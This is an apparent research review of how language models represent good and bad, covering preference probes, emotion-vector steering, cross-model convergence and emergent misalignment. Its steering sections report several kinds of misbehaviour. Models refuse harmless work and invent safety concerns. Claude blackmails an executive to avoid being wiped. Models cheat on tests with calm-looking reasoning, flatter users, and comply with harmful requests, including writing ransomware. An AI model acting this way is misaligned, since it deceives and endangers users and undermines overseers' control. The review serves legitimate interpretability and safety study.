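To test the third condition, the researchers gave the model two tasks, then added the preference vector to the activations for one and subtracted it from the activations for the other. They steered at layer 23 of Gemma's 62, with a strength of up to 6% of the typical length of an activation vector. The model's probability of choosing the steered task went from about 0.01 at one extreme of steering strength to 0.99 at the other. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The vector worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless.

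The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was already undecided. The newer study found that steering works mainly between layers 17 and 26, whereas the earlier probe came from layer 31, which may explain much of the difference. The researchers also chose the 6% limit after looking at the results, so the extreme values make the effect look slightly stronger than it is.

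A bigger limitation is that none of the methods tested produced a comparable swing in Qwen. The probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's, but there is no evidence so far that Qwen uses the direction to make its choices.

### Preference or compliance

Perhaps the vector tracks how well a task fits the prompt. The Kross prompt tells the model to enjoy cruelty, so Kross's preferences are nearly the same as what the prompt asks for. A result about truth makes this explanation more plausible. With no character prompt, the probe scores true statements higher than false ones. When the prompt makes Gemma a compulsive liar, and so calls for false statements, the false ones score higher by almost as much.

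Steering provides the best evidence against this explanation. If the vector made the model more obedient to the prompt, adding it to either task should push Kross towards the harmful one. Instead, adding it to the helpful task makes Kross pick that task. The researchers also used prompts that gave the model opposing attitudes to parts of the same task, such as loving mathematics and finding cheese tedious, and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify which attitude should take priority, but changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in choice at 0.88.

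The vector could still mark a task as the one to do, whatever the reason. A waiter who writes down an order marks a dish as the one to bring, whether or not he would eat it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out. If Wedgwood is right that "better" gets its meaning from its role in choosing, such a mark would be a large part of representing the task as better. But it wouldn't show what the model favours when nobody has told it what to do.

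Steering Gemma when it has no tasks to choose between suggests that the vector does more than mark which task to do. Pushing its activations in the negative direction made it refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify refusing. Pushing them far enough in the positive direction made it turn down work as beneath it. Its stated willingness rose from 0 to 12 on a scale that stops at 10. If the vector only marked a task for doing, stronger positive steering should have made Gemma more compliant.

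### Emotion vectors and preferences

Gilg and colleagues trained their probe on choices, so it's unsurprising that the probe is related to choosing. Sofroniew and colleagues instead derived their emotion vectors from stories, and tested whether these vectors were related to Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences.

Researchers wrote 64 activities and asked the model which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They turned the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. They then asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured activation along emotion vectors on the words that named the activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and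 along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

The researchers also steered the model by adding emotion vectors to its activations on the words for half the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, while adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen over another half the time would then be chosen 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the original correlation (*r* = 0.85).

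This is good evidence that a direction built from words about feelings can affect preferences. But steering might change what an option means as well as how favourable it is. With "hostile" added, "format data into tables" might come to represent doing the work for an unpleasant client, and the model could reject the task because of the client.

The model also only had to say which activity it preferred, whereas Gilg and colleagues' models had to carry out the task they chose. Stated preferences seem to be a fair guide to behaviour in at least some settings. *New experimental paper on LLM welfare* compares what models say they prefer with what they do in a virtual environment, including when their choices carry costs and rewards, and reports that the two kinds of measure supported each other to a notable degree.

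### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

Steering a model while it writes also changes its words, and the model may then base its choice on those words. Cameron Berg and Caspar Kaiser designed their study, *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, to rule this out.

In the experiments, a model visits two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. At every visit it writes a few sentences about its experience. At the end it chooses which zone to continue in. In the main version, the model writes all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then run the finished text through the model again, adding a valence vector only during the visits to one zone. They switch the steering off before asking the model to choose.

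The words are therefore the same in every condition. What differs is the KV cache, the store of key and value vectors that a transformer keeps for earlier tokens and that its attention heads draw on later. The researchers measured the choice as

$$m=\log p_S-\log p_U$$

where *p*<sub>S</sub> is the probability of naming the steered zone and *p*<sub>U</sub> that of naming the other. They compared *m* with and without the steered cache.

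In OLMo 2 32B, the main model, positive steering raised *m* and negative steering lowered it, roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Four of the other six models showed a similar effect. The exceptions were Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

Several checks make it likely that valence is responsible. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed in all five models. If steering had only made a zone's name stand out, the model should have named it more often in answer to both questions. Vectors for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow had smaller effects. Most of the models could still repeat the first description of a zone about as accurately as before, so the steering hadn't simply corrupted their record of the text.

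Gemma's result is odd because Gemma is the model whose choices Gilg and colleagues could control almost completely. They used a vector trained on choices between real tasks, while Berg and Kaiser derived theirs from passages about feelings and tested it on a choice between empty labels. Either difference might explain the discrepancy. Gemma may represent pleasant feelings along one direction and the tasks it favours along another.

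Berg and Kaiser also tested whose state the model acts on. They rewrote the visits so that a person called Maya made them. In the three models they tested, steering Maya's visits moved the model's own choice as much as steering its own visits did. They then told the model that Sam had never been to either zone and asked which one Sam would choose. The model's predictions about Sam shifted at least as much as its own choice.

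The steering therefore seems to make the model represent the zone as good or bad for anyone. Someone who reads a glowing restaurant review will want to eat there and will expect strangers to want to as well. Similarly, the model may have come to represent one zone as pleasant, and it may have a general tendency to pick pleasant places. It is still acting on the valence, but this doesn't require it to represent what is good for itself in particular.

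### When valence starts to affect choice

OLMo's developers released copies of the model from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could look for the stage at which the effect appears. They gave each copy the same transcripts and steering. Hidden valence barely affected the base model's choice, and the effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example replies. The effect reached roughly its full size during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to train the model to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

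The valence vector hardly changed between training stages. When the researchers computed it separately at each stage, the cosines between the results were close to 1. The base model already had a clear good–bad axis, and later training connected it to the model's choices. In this experiment, then, finding the axis in the base model was not enough to show that the model would act on it.

The base model had no training in answering users, so it may not have treated the final question as a choice. The written descriptions hardly affected its choice either, even though some of the steered transcripts included descriptions of one zone as terrifying and the other as exhilarating. A fairer test would place the same decision in a story, because a base model can predict what a character will do.

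Base models contain a good deal of information about preferences. In the earlier report from Gilg's project, a probe on the base version of Gemma predicted the chat model's utilities at 0.63. The report suggests two explanations. The base model may represent what its current character values, which later training reuses for the assistant, or it may have only descriptive features that correlate with value. For example, a system could track "this action leads to food" without that feature contributing to wanting food.

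The DPO result fits the second explanation, though it doesn't exclude the first. By contrast, the slides for the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* attribute Gilg and colleagues' findings more to the modelling of personas than to reinforcement learning in post-training.

### Axes built from success and reward

All the axes so far depend on human descriptions or on the model's choices. Success can also distinguish the good end of an axis from the bad end. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives only +1 or −1 after each attempt. Suppose the rule is to include a dash, the player has worked this out, and the next paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it". The researchers averaged the activations of Qwen3 8B on the words after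 the dash and subtracted the average on the words before it. They then averaged these differences over many conversations and 50 different rules to get the axis.

The words after the dash also come later in the paragraph, so the axis might partly track position. Other tests make it unlikely that position is the whole explanation. Correct code scored higher than corrupted code. Pushing the activations towards high value made the model more likely to answer that its unfinished solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct, and less likely to stop and reconsider. The same push made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the solution would be *incorrect*.

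The axis seems to measure whether the current attempt is going well rather than whether an option is attractive. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word from a list. After training, the preferred word had the highest value among the options in 36% of trials, up from 21%, but only when it appeared in the model's own answer. Steering a word in the user's list towards high value didn't make the model choose it.

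A second axis behaved more like a preference. Jiang and colleagues built it by contrasting whole paragraphs from just before and just after the first approval. When they added this axis to a word in the user's list, the model picked that word 44% of the time, up from 38%.

Among real user prompts, requests to extract figures from a text in a fixed format scored highest. A question about whether Taiwan is part of China and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake* scored among the lowest. A plan to kill everyone could score high on such an axis if it was going smoothly, much as a burglar in Geach's example can be a good burglar by being skilled at burglary.

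In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used actual rewards to train several language models to move through a maze of emoji. One emoji earned a reward, another a punishment and a third nothing. They chose emoji with no obvious emotional associations and checked that swapping their roles made no difference. They then computed one vector for moves that ended in reward and another for moves that ended in punishment.

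The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. This would be true by construction if there were only two kinds of move, but the vectors remained opposed when the researchers measured both relative to the neutral moves. The punishment vector also aligned with negative emotion concepts. Steering with it made the models describe themselves negatively, express uncertainty, refuse requests and repeatedly reverse their reasoning. The reward vector had the opposite effects.

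These effects also appeared in models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the training used an existing axis that represents how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals. They do not claim that the system feels anything.

Their work identifies the good end more firmly, because reward determines it and nobody has to label sunshine as good and death as bad. But that end is good relative to the goal being rewarded. If developers accidentally rewarded a model for deceiving people, successful deception would presumably fall at the good end. The match with emotion concepts suggests that what a model learned from human writing about joy and misery also helps it represent its own success and failure.

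### From definitions to decisions

A model might define honesty perfectly but never apply the concept when deciding what to do. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested six small open models on ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest. For each value, they trained a probe on 720 short passages, some about the value in general terms and others unrelated to it. The probes also responded to stories that never named the value, such as one about children who spend hours deciphering an old diary, and to the models' reasoning about decisions.

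Zhang and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the models. Adding the curiosity direction made a model more likely to judge that an event involved curiosity and to choose a treasure hunt over a piano class. But steering had no significant effect on whether the models judged an abstract passage to be about the value being steered. The researchers suggest that abstract values are stable anchors, which guide decisions and resist change.

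The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, which probably accounts for the difference. The models were almost certain about the abstract passages, but the researchers had removed the events and decisions that the models were too certain about. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a "yes" by 7.4 in every case. A probability of 50% then rises to 88%, but one of 99.9% rises only to 99.99%. Steering would therefore seem to have a large effect on the events and decisions and almost none on the abstract passages. A fair comparison would use abstract passages that the models were undecided about.

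The study shows that a direction learned from general descriptions can change particular decisions. It is less clear whether the models valued curiosity. Pushing a model towards the *topic* of curiosity could make it pick the option that best matches that topic, just as someone who has been reading about Italy might order pasta.

### From preference to conduct

In most of these experiments, the model chooses from a list of options. Outside experiments, a dangerous request usually comes without listed alternatives, and in agentic work the model may not have been told that a harmful option exists.

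Gilg and colleagues tested the preference vector in both situations. Without steering, Gemma complied with none of their harmful requests. Adding the vector at 5% strength raised compliance to 65%, and some replies contained working ransomware. In another test, a long and mostly routine business prompt included a request to draft an email tipping off a friend about an unannounced takeover. Adding the vector to the words describing the tip-off suppressed the ethical warning Gemma would otherwise have given. Subtracting it from the matching words in an innocent version made Gemma invent an ethical problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered a neutral part of the same prompt.

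These results link preference to behaviour fairly directly, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed how favourable one detail was. But the results come from one model, and from the vector that already controlled that model's choices.

Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo, told it only that an "adjustment" was in effect, and gave it a tool that would clear the adjustment from its next reply. OLMo used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering and 21% under weaker negative steering, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and about 7% when steered in random directions. But OLMo could also read its own gloomy replies, so it may have been reacting to the text. In Qwen, by contrast, the pain vector of Tagliabue and colleagues made the model less likely to press a button for relief.

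Valence is a poor guide to whether a model will behave well. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. Adding either a "happy" or a "sad" vector made blackmail less common. With "desperate" added at 5% strength, the model blackmailed him in 72% of trials, and with "calm" added it never did. When steered strongly toward anger, the model told the whole company about the executive's affair and so lost its leverage.

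Adding pleasant emotions could also make the model behave worse. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to flatter users. For example, with "loving" added, it encouraged a user who believed their paintings predicted disasters.

The effect on the model's behavior may not show in its written reasoning. In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% at one extreme of steering to about 70% at the other. In one transcript they examined closely, the model's reasoning stayed calm and methodical while it built a solution that worked only for the test cases.

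It isn't clear whether steering made blackmail seem better to the model or made the model choose blackmail despite still rating it as bad. With nervousness suppressed, the model argued that its plan was "ethically justified", which looks like a changed evaluation. With calm suppressed, it wrote "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL.", which looks more like choosing the lesser of two evils. But the model's written reasoning is weak evidence of how it evaluated blackmail. A better test would be to read a preference vector on the blackmail option during the steered runs, before the model acts, and compare it with the readings for the alternatives.

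## Whether different models arrange good and bad alike

Researchers have run most of the experiments so far on one model or a handful. Another model could have the arrangement the forum commenter worried about, with death between sunshine and lollypops. If every model researchers examine arranges good and bad in much the same way, they have some reason to expect the same of the next one.

How strongly the models' agreement suggests that they are right depends on why they agree. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of placing a certain harmful plan among the good things. If the models make their mistakes independently, all five will misplace it only once in 100,000 times. But if the mistake comes from the way people write about such plans, and all five models learned from much the same writing, they will misplace it together about one time in ten. Consulting the other four models would then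 be much like buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true, an example from Wittgenstein.

Shared text also makes an alien arrangement of good and bad less likely. A forum commenter called beren argues that base models already represent human values very well, because people express those values in writing, so later training only has to give them priority. Beren adds that this reasoning does not extend to aligning a model to a morality found nowhere in human text. The argument seems right for models trained the way current ones are. It is less reassuring about a system that learned mainly from something else, such as rewards in a simulated world, and even complete agreement among language models would not be evidence about that system.

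### Same neighbours, different distances

If the Platonic representation hypothesis of Minyoung Huh and colleagues is right, more capable models should arrange things more similarly, even when one learned from images and another from text. Researchers test this by giving pictures to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model, then comparing the two arrangements.

Some measures compare quantities such as distances or correlations, as Laakso and Cottrell did. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two arrangements match up to rotation and overall size. Other measures only ask whether each item has the same neighbours in both models:

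$$\text{overlap}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\ \frac{\#(X_i\cap Y_i)}{k}$$

Here *X*ᵢ is the set of the *k* items closest to item *i* in model *X*, *Y*ᵢ is the same for model *Y*, and # is the number of items in both sets. In the toy network, sunshine and lollypops are 2.8 apart, and so are fear and death. A second network might put the first pair 1 apart and the second pair 10 apart, with a gap of 50 between the pairs. Every concept would still have the same nearest neighbour, so with *k* = 1 the overlap would be perfect.

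*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores favour large models. CKA gives even unrelated arrangements a positive score when there are many dimensions and few samples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances to match by luck. To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, recomputed the best match many times, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

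They applied this to 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. CKA correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability before the correction and at 0.45 afterwards. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between items.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, pointed out that these two measures differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. So they built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they joined all 1,024 items with the 1,023 links that have the smallest total length, and then counted the links that both models shared. This agreement survived the correction in all 204 pairings.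 Next, they reduced the weight of a shared link according to how much the two models disagreed about its length *d*:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

When τ is 0.1, a 10% disagreement cuts a link's weight to 0.39. At that setting, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global measure kept 35%. Larger models lost their advantage as the penalty became stricter, which is more informative than the lower scores because any penalty of this kind lowers scores.

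These results are some evidence against very different arrangements, but they cover captions on many subjects and don't test value separately. Shared neighbours are also weaker evidence of a similar arrangement for good and bad than for most concepts, because opposites tend to be neighbours. Two models could both put "happy" next to "sad" even if only one of them had a usable direction separating the two.

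Landau and Keren see the retreat from comparing distances to comparing neighbours as a sign that their problem of the badly lit horse matters in practice, and they suggest studying how models use their representations in tasks. Usama and Chang (2026) did something close to this in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They gave fourteen language models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' activations were more alike on questions that most models got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), though mathematics was the exception.

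The CKA values mean little on their own, since networks with random weights scored 0.864 with one another. But neighbour overlap, which chance inflates far less, showed the same gap (0.645 against 0.584). So models can have closely similar representations of things they all get wrong. The gap also appeared in the questions about popular misconceptions, which are the closest the study comes to errors learned from people.

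The similarity also fell sharply partway through the networks. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. If representations of good and bad follow the same pattern, two models could represent a harmful request similarly in earlier layers but process it quite differently in later ones.

Text encoders offer more striking evidence of shared structure. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, a method that learns to translate one encoder's vectors into another's without examples of the same text encoded by both. In one test, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one 99% of the time. Without translation, the closest candidate was almost never the correct one.

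This is the brain-scan experiment of Raizada and Connolly on a much larger scale, and without labelled data from other subjects. It suggests that real arrangements of text are irregular enough to match in only one way. If good and bad were mirror images in these encoders, the method could not have told a cheerful text from its gloomy counterpart. But the encoders are built to place similar texts together, not to choose actions. The method also trained on similar collections of text for both encoders, so the worry about shared sources remains.

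### Emotion vectors in other models

Human ratings provide a more direct test for an alien arrangement, since researchers can compare each model with people instead of with other models. Several groups have repeated Anthropic's emotion study on open models:

| Model | Correlation with human pleasantness ratings | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the original) | 0.81 | About two thirds of the way through |
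| Gemma 2 27B, base model | 0.72 | 31 of 46 |
| Apertus 8B | 0.76 | 31 of 32 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 16 of 42 |

All four figures are for the first principal component of the emotion vectors. The last two are the best results from any layer, which makes them look a little better than they should.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the original method as closely as possible on the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found much the same valence axis in this model, which had no training as an assistant. The starting vectors for the tokens already gave a correlation of 0.48, so some of the axis was present before the first layer. But Claude wrote all 205,200 stories, so the study shows how Gemma represents emotions as Claude describes them.

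van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested whether the author of the stories matters. They had Apertus and Gemma 4 E4B each write a set, and ran both models on both sets. Valence appeared in all four combinations, with peak correlations from 0.72 to 0.83. Arousal depended heavily on the author. Its best correlations were above 0.4 with Gemma's stories, but no higher than 0.21 with those by Apertus.

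The first component tracked valence at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was almost unrelated to pleasantness until halfway through the network. In Gemma 4 E4B, it tracked pleasantness well in the early layers but, on the Apertus stories, was almost unrelated to it by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed only gradually there, so valence may have moved to another component. In the much larger Gemma 4 31B, *Gemotions* reports a first component running from terrified to cheerful at all eleven layers it examined.

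The valence axis changed direction between layers even within one model. On Apertus's own stories, the cosine between the valence directions of any two layers was between -0.49 and 0.49. Some of this variation is probably noise, since there were only nine stories per emotion. Still, applying one layer's axis to another layer could give meaningless readings, so an axis from one model is unlikely to work in another without translation.

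In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeated the study of 64 activities on Llama 3.1 8B. The correlations between emotion activations and the model's preferences were close to Claude's. Activation along "hostile", for instance, correlated with preferences at −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude. But when Hong steered Llama by adding emotion vectors to its activations, emotions associated with preferred activities lowered its preferences (*r* = −0.96), whereas they had raised Claude's (*r* = 0.85).

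Hong thinks positive emotions made Llama reject harmful activities much more strongly, and that this outweighed the gains for pleasant ones. An earlier run without the unsafe and misaligned activities supports this, since it had a small effect in the expected direction. Claude showed no such reversal with a similar mix of activities, so the explanation holds only if the two models really differ.

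The effects in Llama were also tiny. Adding "content" changed the steered activities' scores by −4.6 points on average, whereas adding "blissful" in Claude changed them by +212. Llama's scores covered a narrower range, but after adjusting for that, the effect was still about thirteen times smaller. Hong steered at a single layer, and the original study may have used several, so a stronger intervention might give a different sign. Until someone tries it, the safest conclusion is that two models can have matching valence axes even if the same steering affects their choices differently.

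### Narrow training with broad effects

Since 2025, researchers have studied *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. A commenter on the forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* writes that models seem to have a concept of "general evil" that covers writing bad code, giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler, and that one or a few directions in the residual stream often control it.

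This is fairly good evidence against models arranging good and bad in a way alien to people. Insecure code and praise for Hitler share no topic or vocabulary, so a model that connects them must be using something like the fact that people condemn both.

That connection might depend on how the network represents characters rather than acts. According to the persona account of Marks and colleagues, training on insecure code could make the network more likely to play someone who would write it on purpose, and in human writing such people do other bad things too. The "evil" direction would then represent a kind of character. The network could still represent each act as wrong, as it might when playing Damien Kross, while playing a character who is keener on such acts. Comparing readings of a wrongness vector and a preference vector from before and after the narrow training would help to separate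 these possibilities.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow training causes broad misbehaviour but affects some questions much more than others. Activations recorded before the narrow training, even those from the base model, could predict which answers would become misaligned. The training also shifted activations for its own prompts and for unrelated test questions in overlapping ways. This suggests that narrow training uses structure the model already had.

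The overlap doesn't prove that the shared structure represents evil, because any fine-tuning might shift all of a model's activations in a common way, for example by making its answers shorter. Comparing the shift with one from equally narrow but harmless training would show how much of the shift is specific to bad behaviour.

### A pro-human direction in OLMo-3

In a small project with almost no budget, an independent researcher looked for a direction representing "pro-human values" in OLMo-3-32B, a base model with 64 layers, and tested whether it carried over to other models. The researcher published both the failures and the successes, and they illustrate most of the difficulties in comparing models.

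The researcher started with 135 pairs of responses covering fifteen themes, including empathy, privacy and fairness. In each pair, one response was more considerate of people than the other. The researcher trained a probe to distinguish the two using the activation at the last token, then removed the parts of the probe's direction that tracked length and sentiment.

The direction had a cosine of about 0 with a separately built valence direction and 0.15 with a direction for acting rather than staying passive. The second value is small, but about ten times what is typical for two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The researcher also wrote six pairs in which both options were equally assertive, such as confronting an issue while treating everyone with respect or while humiliating everyone publicly. The direction ranked the kind option higher in all six pairs. Chance would produce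 that result once in 64 attempts, so it is encouraging, but six pairs can't rule out that the direction responds to words like "respect".

The same examples didn't determine a single direction. The difference of means and another standard method each gave a direction about 65 degrees from the probe's (cosine 0.40–0.44). With 270 responses in 5,120 dimensions, many directions separate the examples perfectly, and each method gives a different one, so it would be a mistake to treat any of them as *the* pro-human axis of OLMo-3.

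Probe accuracy didn't help the researcher choose a layer either, because the probe perfectly separated held-out examples at all five layers tried (16, 24, 32, 40 and 48). Steering worked cleanly at layer 24, worked at layer 32 until it became too strong, and did almost nothing at layers 40 and 48. Even at layer 24, the added vector was 50–100% as long as a typical activation vector, whereas Gilg and colleagues needed no more than 6% to control Gemma's choices.

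#### A game for fooling the direction

The researcher then turned the direction into a public game called Steering Arena. Players submit a short text *s*, and the game places it before sixteen neutral prompts and measures how far the activation **h** turns towards the direction **d**:

$$\text{score}(s)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{p}\Big[\cos\big(\mathbf{h}(s+p),\mathbf{d}\big)-\cos\big(\mathbf{h}(p),\mathbf{d}\big)\Big]$$

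One leaderboard ranks the most pro-human texts, and another ranks the most anti-human texts. The top pro-human entry was a statement to the model that human beings are infinitely valuable. But strings of brackets and emoticons also scored well, and some scored higher than phrases such as "be kind and honest".

The researcher first guessed that these strings pushed the activations in random directions, some of which aligned with **d** by chance. To test this, the researcher compared how far each text moved the activations along **d** with how far it moved them along random directions, and scored texts higher if they moved all sixteen prompts the same way. If the guess were right, the strings should have fallen in the ranking, but one of them rose from 17th to 10th.

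The new scores could in theory reach 71.6, but no entry exceeded 2.0. If a text moved every prompt in the same direction, a score of 2.0 would mean a cosine of 0.028 between that movement and **d**. About one in 44 random directions would have a cosine at least that high. Even the winning texts therefore mostly changed something other than what **d** measures.

#### Testing the entries on other models

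The researcher used the same 135 pairs to build new directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, then scored 80 of the game's entries on all three models. Comparing only the scores for the same texts avoids having to match one model's axis with another's. The correlations between the models' rankings of all 80 entries were 0.45–0.61.

| Entries | Same sign in both Llama models | Rank correlation with Llama 70B |
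|---|---|---|
| 30 most pro-human | 33% | −0.45 |
| 30 most anti-human | 80% | +0.43 |
| 20 from the middle | 0% | About 0 |

Scores for symbol strings carried over between models about as often as scores for ordinary sentences. "Humans are evil" scored negative in all three models, but the sentences about infinitely valuable human beings scored positive in OLMo and negative in Llama 70B. The researcher suggests that the models share a representation of contempt, but that they mix extreme pro-human statements with flattery or instruction-following in different ways.

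The percentages may arise because putting almost any odd text before a prompt pushes the Llama models somewhat towards the anti-human end. Anti-human entries would then keep their sign easily, and pro-human ones would often lose it. If the signs in the Llama models were coin tosses, a quarter of the middle entries would have matched in both, but none did. Subtracting each model's average score on a set of bland sentences would correct for such a push. A constant push wouldn't explain the rank correlations, though, so some of the difference between the two ends is probably real.

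The steering results also give some reason to doubt that the anti-human end is more robust. Pushing OLMo along the pro-human direction reliably made its text more considerate, but pushing it the opposite way often produced considerate text or nonsense.

These results all rest on 135 pairs that were drafted by a language model and skew towards the workplace. The researcher is also having people compare 200 pairs of steered and unsteered texts without knowing which is which, but their ratings aren't in yet. OLMo-3 couldn't replace the human raters, because when asked which of two texts was kinder, it either abstained or changed its answer with the order of the options on 58–72% of pairs. So a model can have a direction that separates kind from cruel responses and still fail to identify the kind one.

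### Has anyone found a natural abstraction of good?

Some people draw a much bolder conclusion from what models have learned, which is that "good" is a *natural abstraction*. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* defines this as a concept that most learning algorithms would favour if they could learn about our universe efficiently. "Tree" is a plausible example. If "good" were one too, even a model trained on something other than human text should tend to learn it, and there would be much less reason to worry that models arrange good and bad in alien ways.

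In *Dialogue*, Gabriel Alfour and davidad, an AI safety researcher, debate whether good is a natural abstraction. Davidad thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models learned the natural abstraction of good and stopped merely mirroring human values. In his view, the most efficient way for a model to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. Alfour replies that neither humans nor machines have found a natural abstraction of good. In a separate dialogue with Vals, davidad considers it unlikely that scaled-up language models would kill everyone.

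Davidad admits that models still often deceive their users. Davidad says a student who understands calculus also makes mistakes in an exam, but different ones from a student who doesn't, and practice is more likely to correct them. The claim that models have grasped what is good is therefore testable in principle, because their moral errors should then look like slips and shrink as they get more time to reason. Davidad blames the deception on hostile system prompts and on reinforcement learning for coding, which sometimes rewards cheating. That may be correct, but unless someone specifies in advance which failures count against the claim, almost any bad behaviour can be dismissed as a slip.

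Much of davidad's confidence comes from long conversations with models. Alfour objects that such conversations change the person having them, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. Another person might therefore have equally long conversations and form a different idea of good. This is a strong objection to using the conversations as evidence, but it doesn't show that davidad's conclusion is false.

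Davidad also cites emergent misalignment. If training a model on one kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds, training it on one kind of good behaviour might lead to other kinds of good behaviour. But this would show only that the model somehow groups good things together, which a model that had perfectly copied the moral outlook of its training text would also do.

The replications of the emotion study have this limitation too, because the agreement they show with human ratings would also appear if models were only copying human values. They also found the valence axis in Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model than GPT-4, so the axis can't be what models gained in the transition davidad proposes. Evidence for a natural abstraction would require cases where copying and understanding lead to different answers. For example, models trained on the writing of very different cultures might come to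 agree on questions that divide those cultures.

A commenter on *Dialogue* reports that early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes gave different political or moral answers depending on the language of the question, and that the answers tended to match the dominant view among that language's speakers. The commenter suggests, roughly, testing whether these differences shrink in newer models, as they should if those models have learned something beyond local opinion. Post-training could also remove the differences by teaching the model one set of views, so the test would work better on base models.

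Alfour mainly argues that if good were a natural abstraction, people would have made more progress on it, and would have a standard definition of morality and reliable methods for solving whole classes of moral problems. Davidad compares good with the integral in mathematics, which has a simple central idea but takes many separate tricks to compute. People could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined integrals in general. Davidad suggests that rights to life and property, and the rule of law, may be early solutions of the same kind. Alfour answers that these rights come with so many qualifications that we plainly don't understand them.

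The comparison shows that progress can be slow even when there is something to find. But people could check the area of a circle by measuring it, and there is no agreed way to check an answer about abortion. Alfour says what would be persuasive, including solutions to long-standing moral dilemmas that become common knowledge, and a breakdown of morality that makes sense to most people both sides consider experts. Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about the classic dilemmas will have cleared up by 2032. Even if it does, people might agree because they have all been consulting the same few models.

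### What a direction contains

A related debate asks how much information it takes to specify what is good. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that human values are learnable only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a small number of channels. It relies on a result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng about learning someone's goals by watching them act. If the goals are a weighted sum of *k* known features, a learner has enough examples when their number *m* satisfies

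$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the error we can tolerate, δ is the chance of failure, and γ measures how far ahead the person plans. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. With γ at 0.99, which means planning about 100 steps ahead, ten features require about 120 million examples and a thousand features require about 21 billion. The post concludes that if values had a thousand dimensions, learning them would be hopeless.

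That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula gives a number of examples that is sufficient, and a learner might need far fewer. The formula also applies to a learner that already has the features and only has to find their weights. A language model gets its features from pre-training, which may be why 135 pairs were enough to find a usable direction in OLMo-3.

The commenter who brought up emergent misalignment took it as further support for the post, arguing that if one direction controls so much bad behaviour, the model's whole understanding of morality might occupy a tiny part of its activation space. Another commenter replied that a model probably has only one or a few directions for "elephant" too, and nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction works only because the rest of the network encodes information about elephants.

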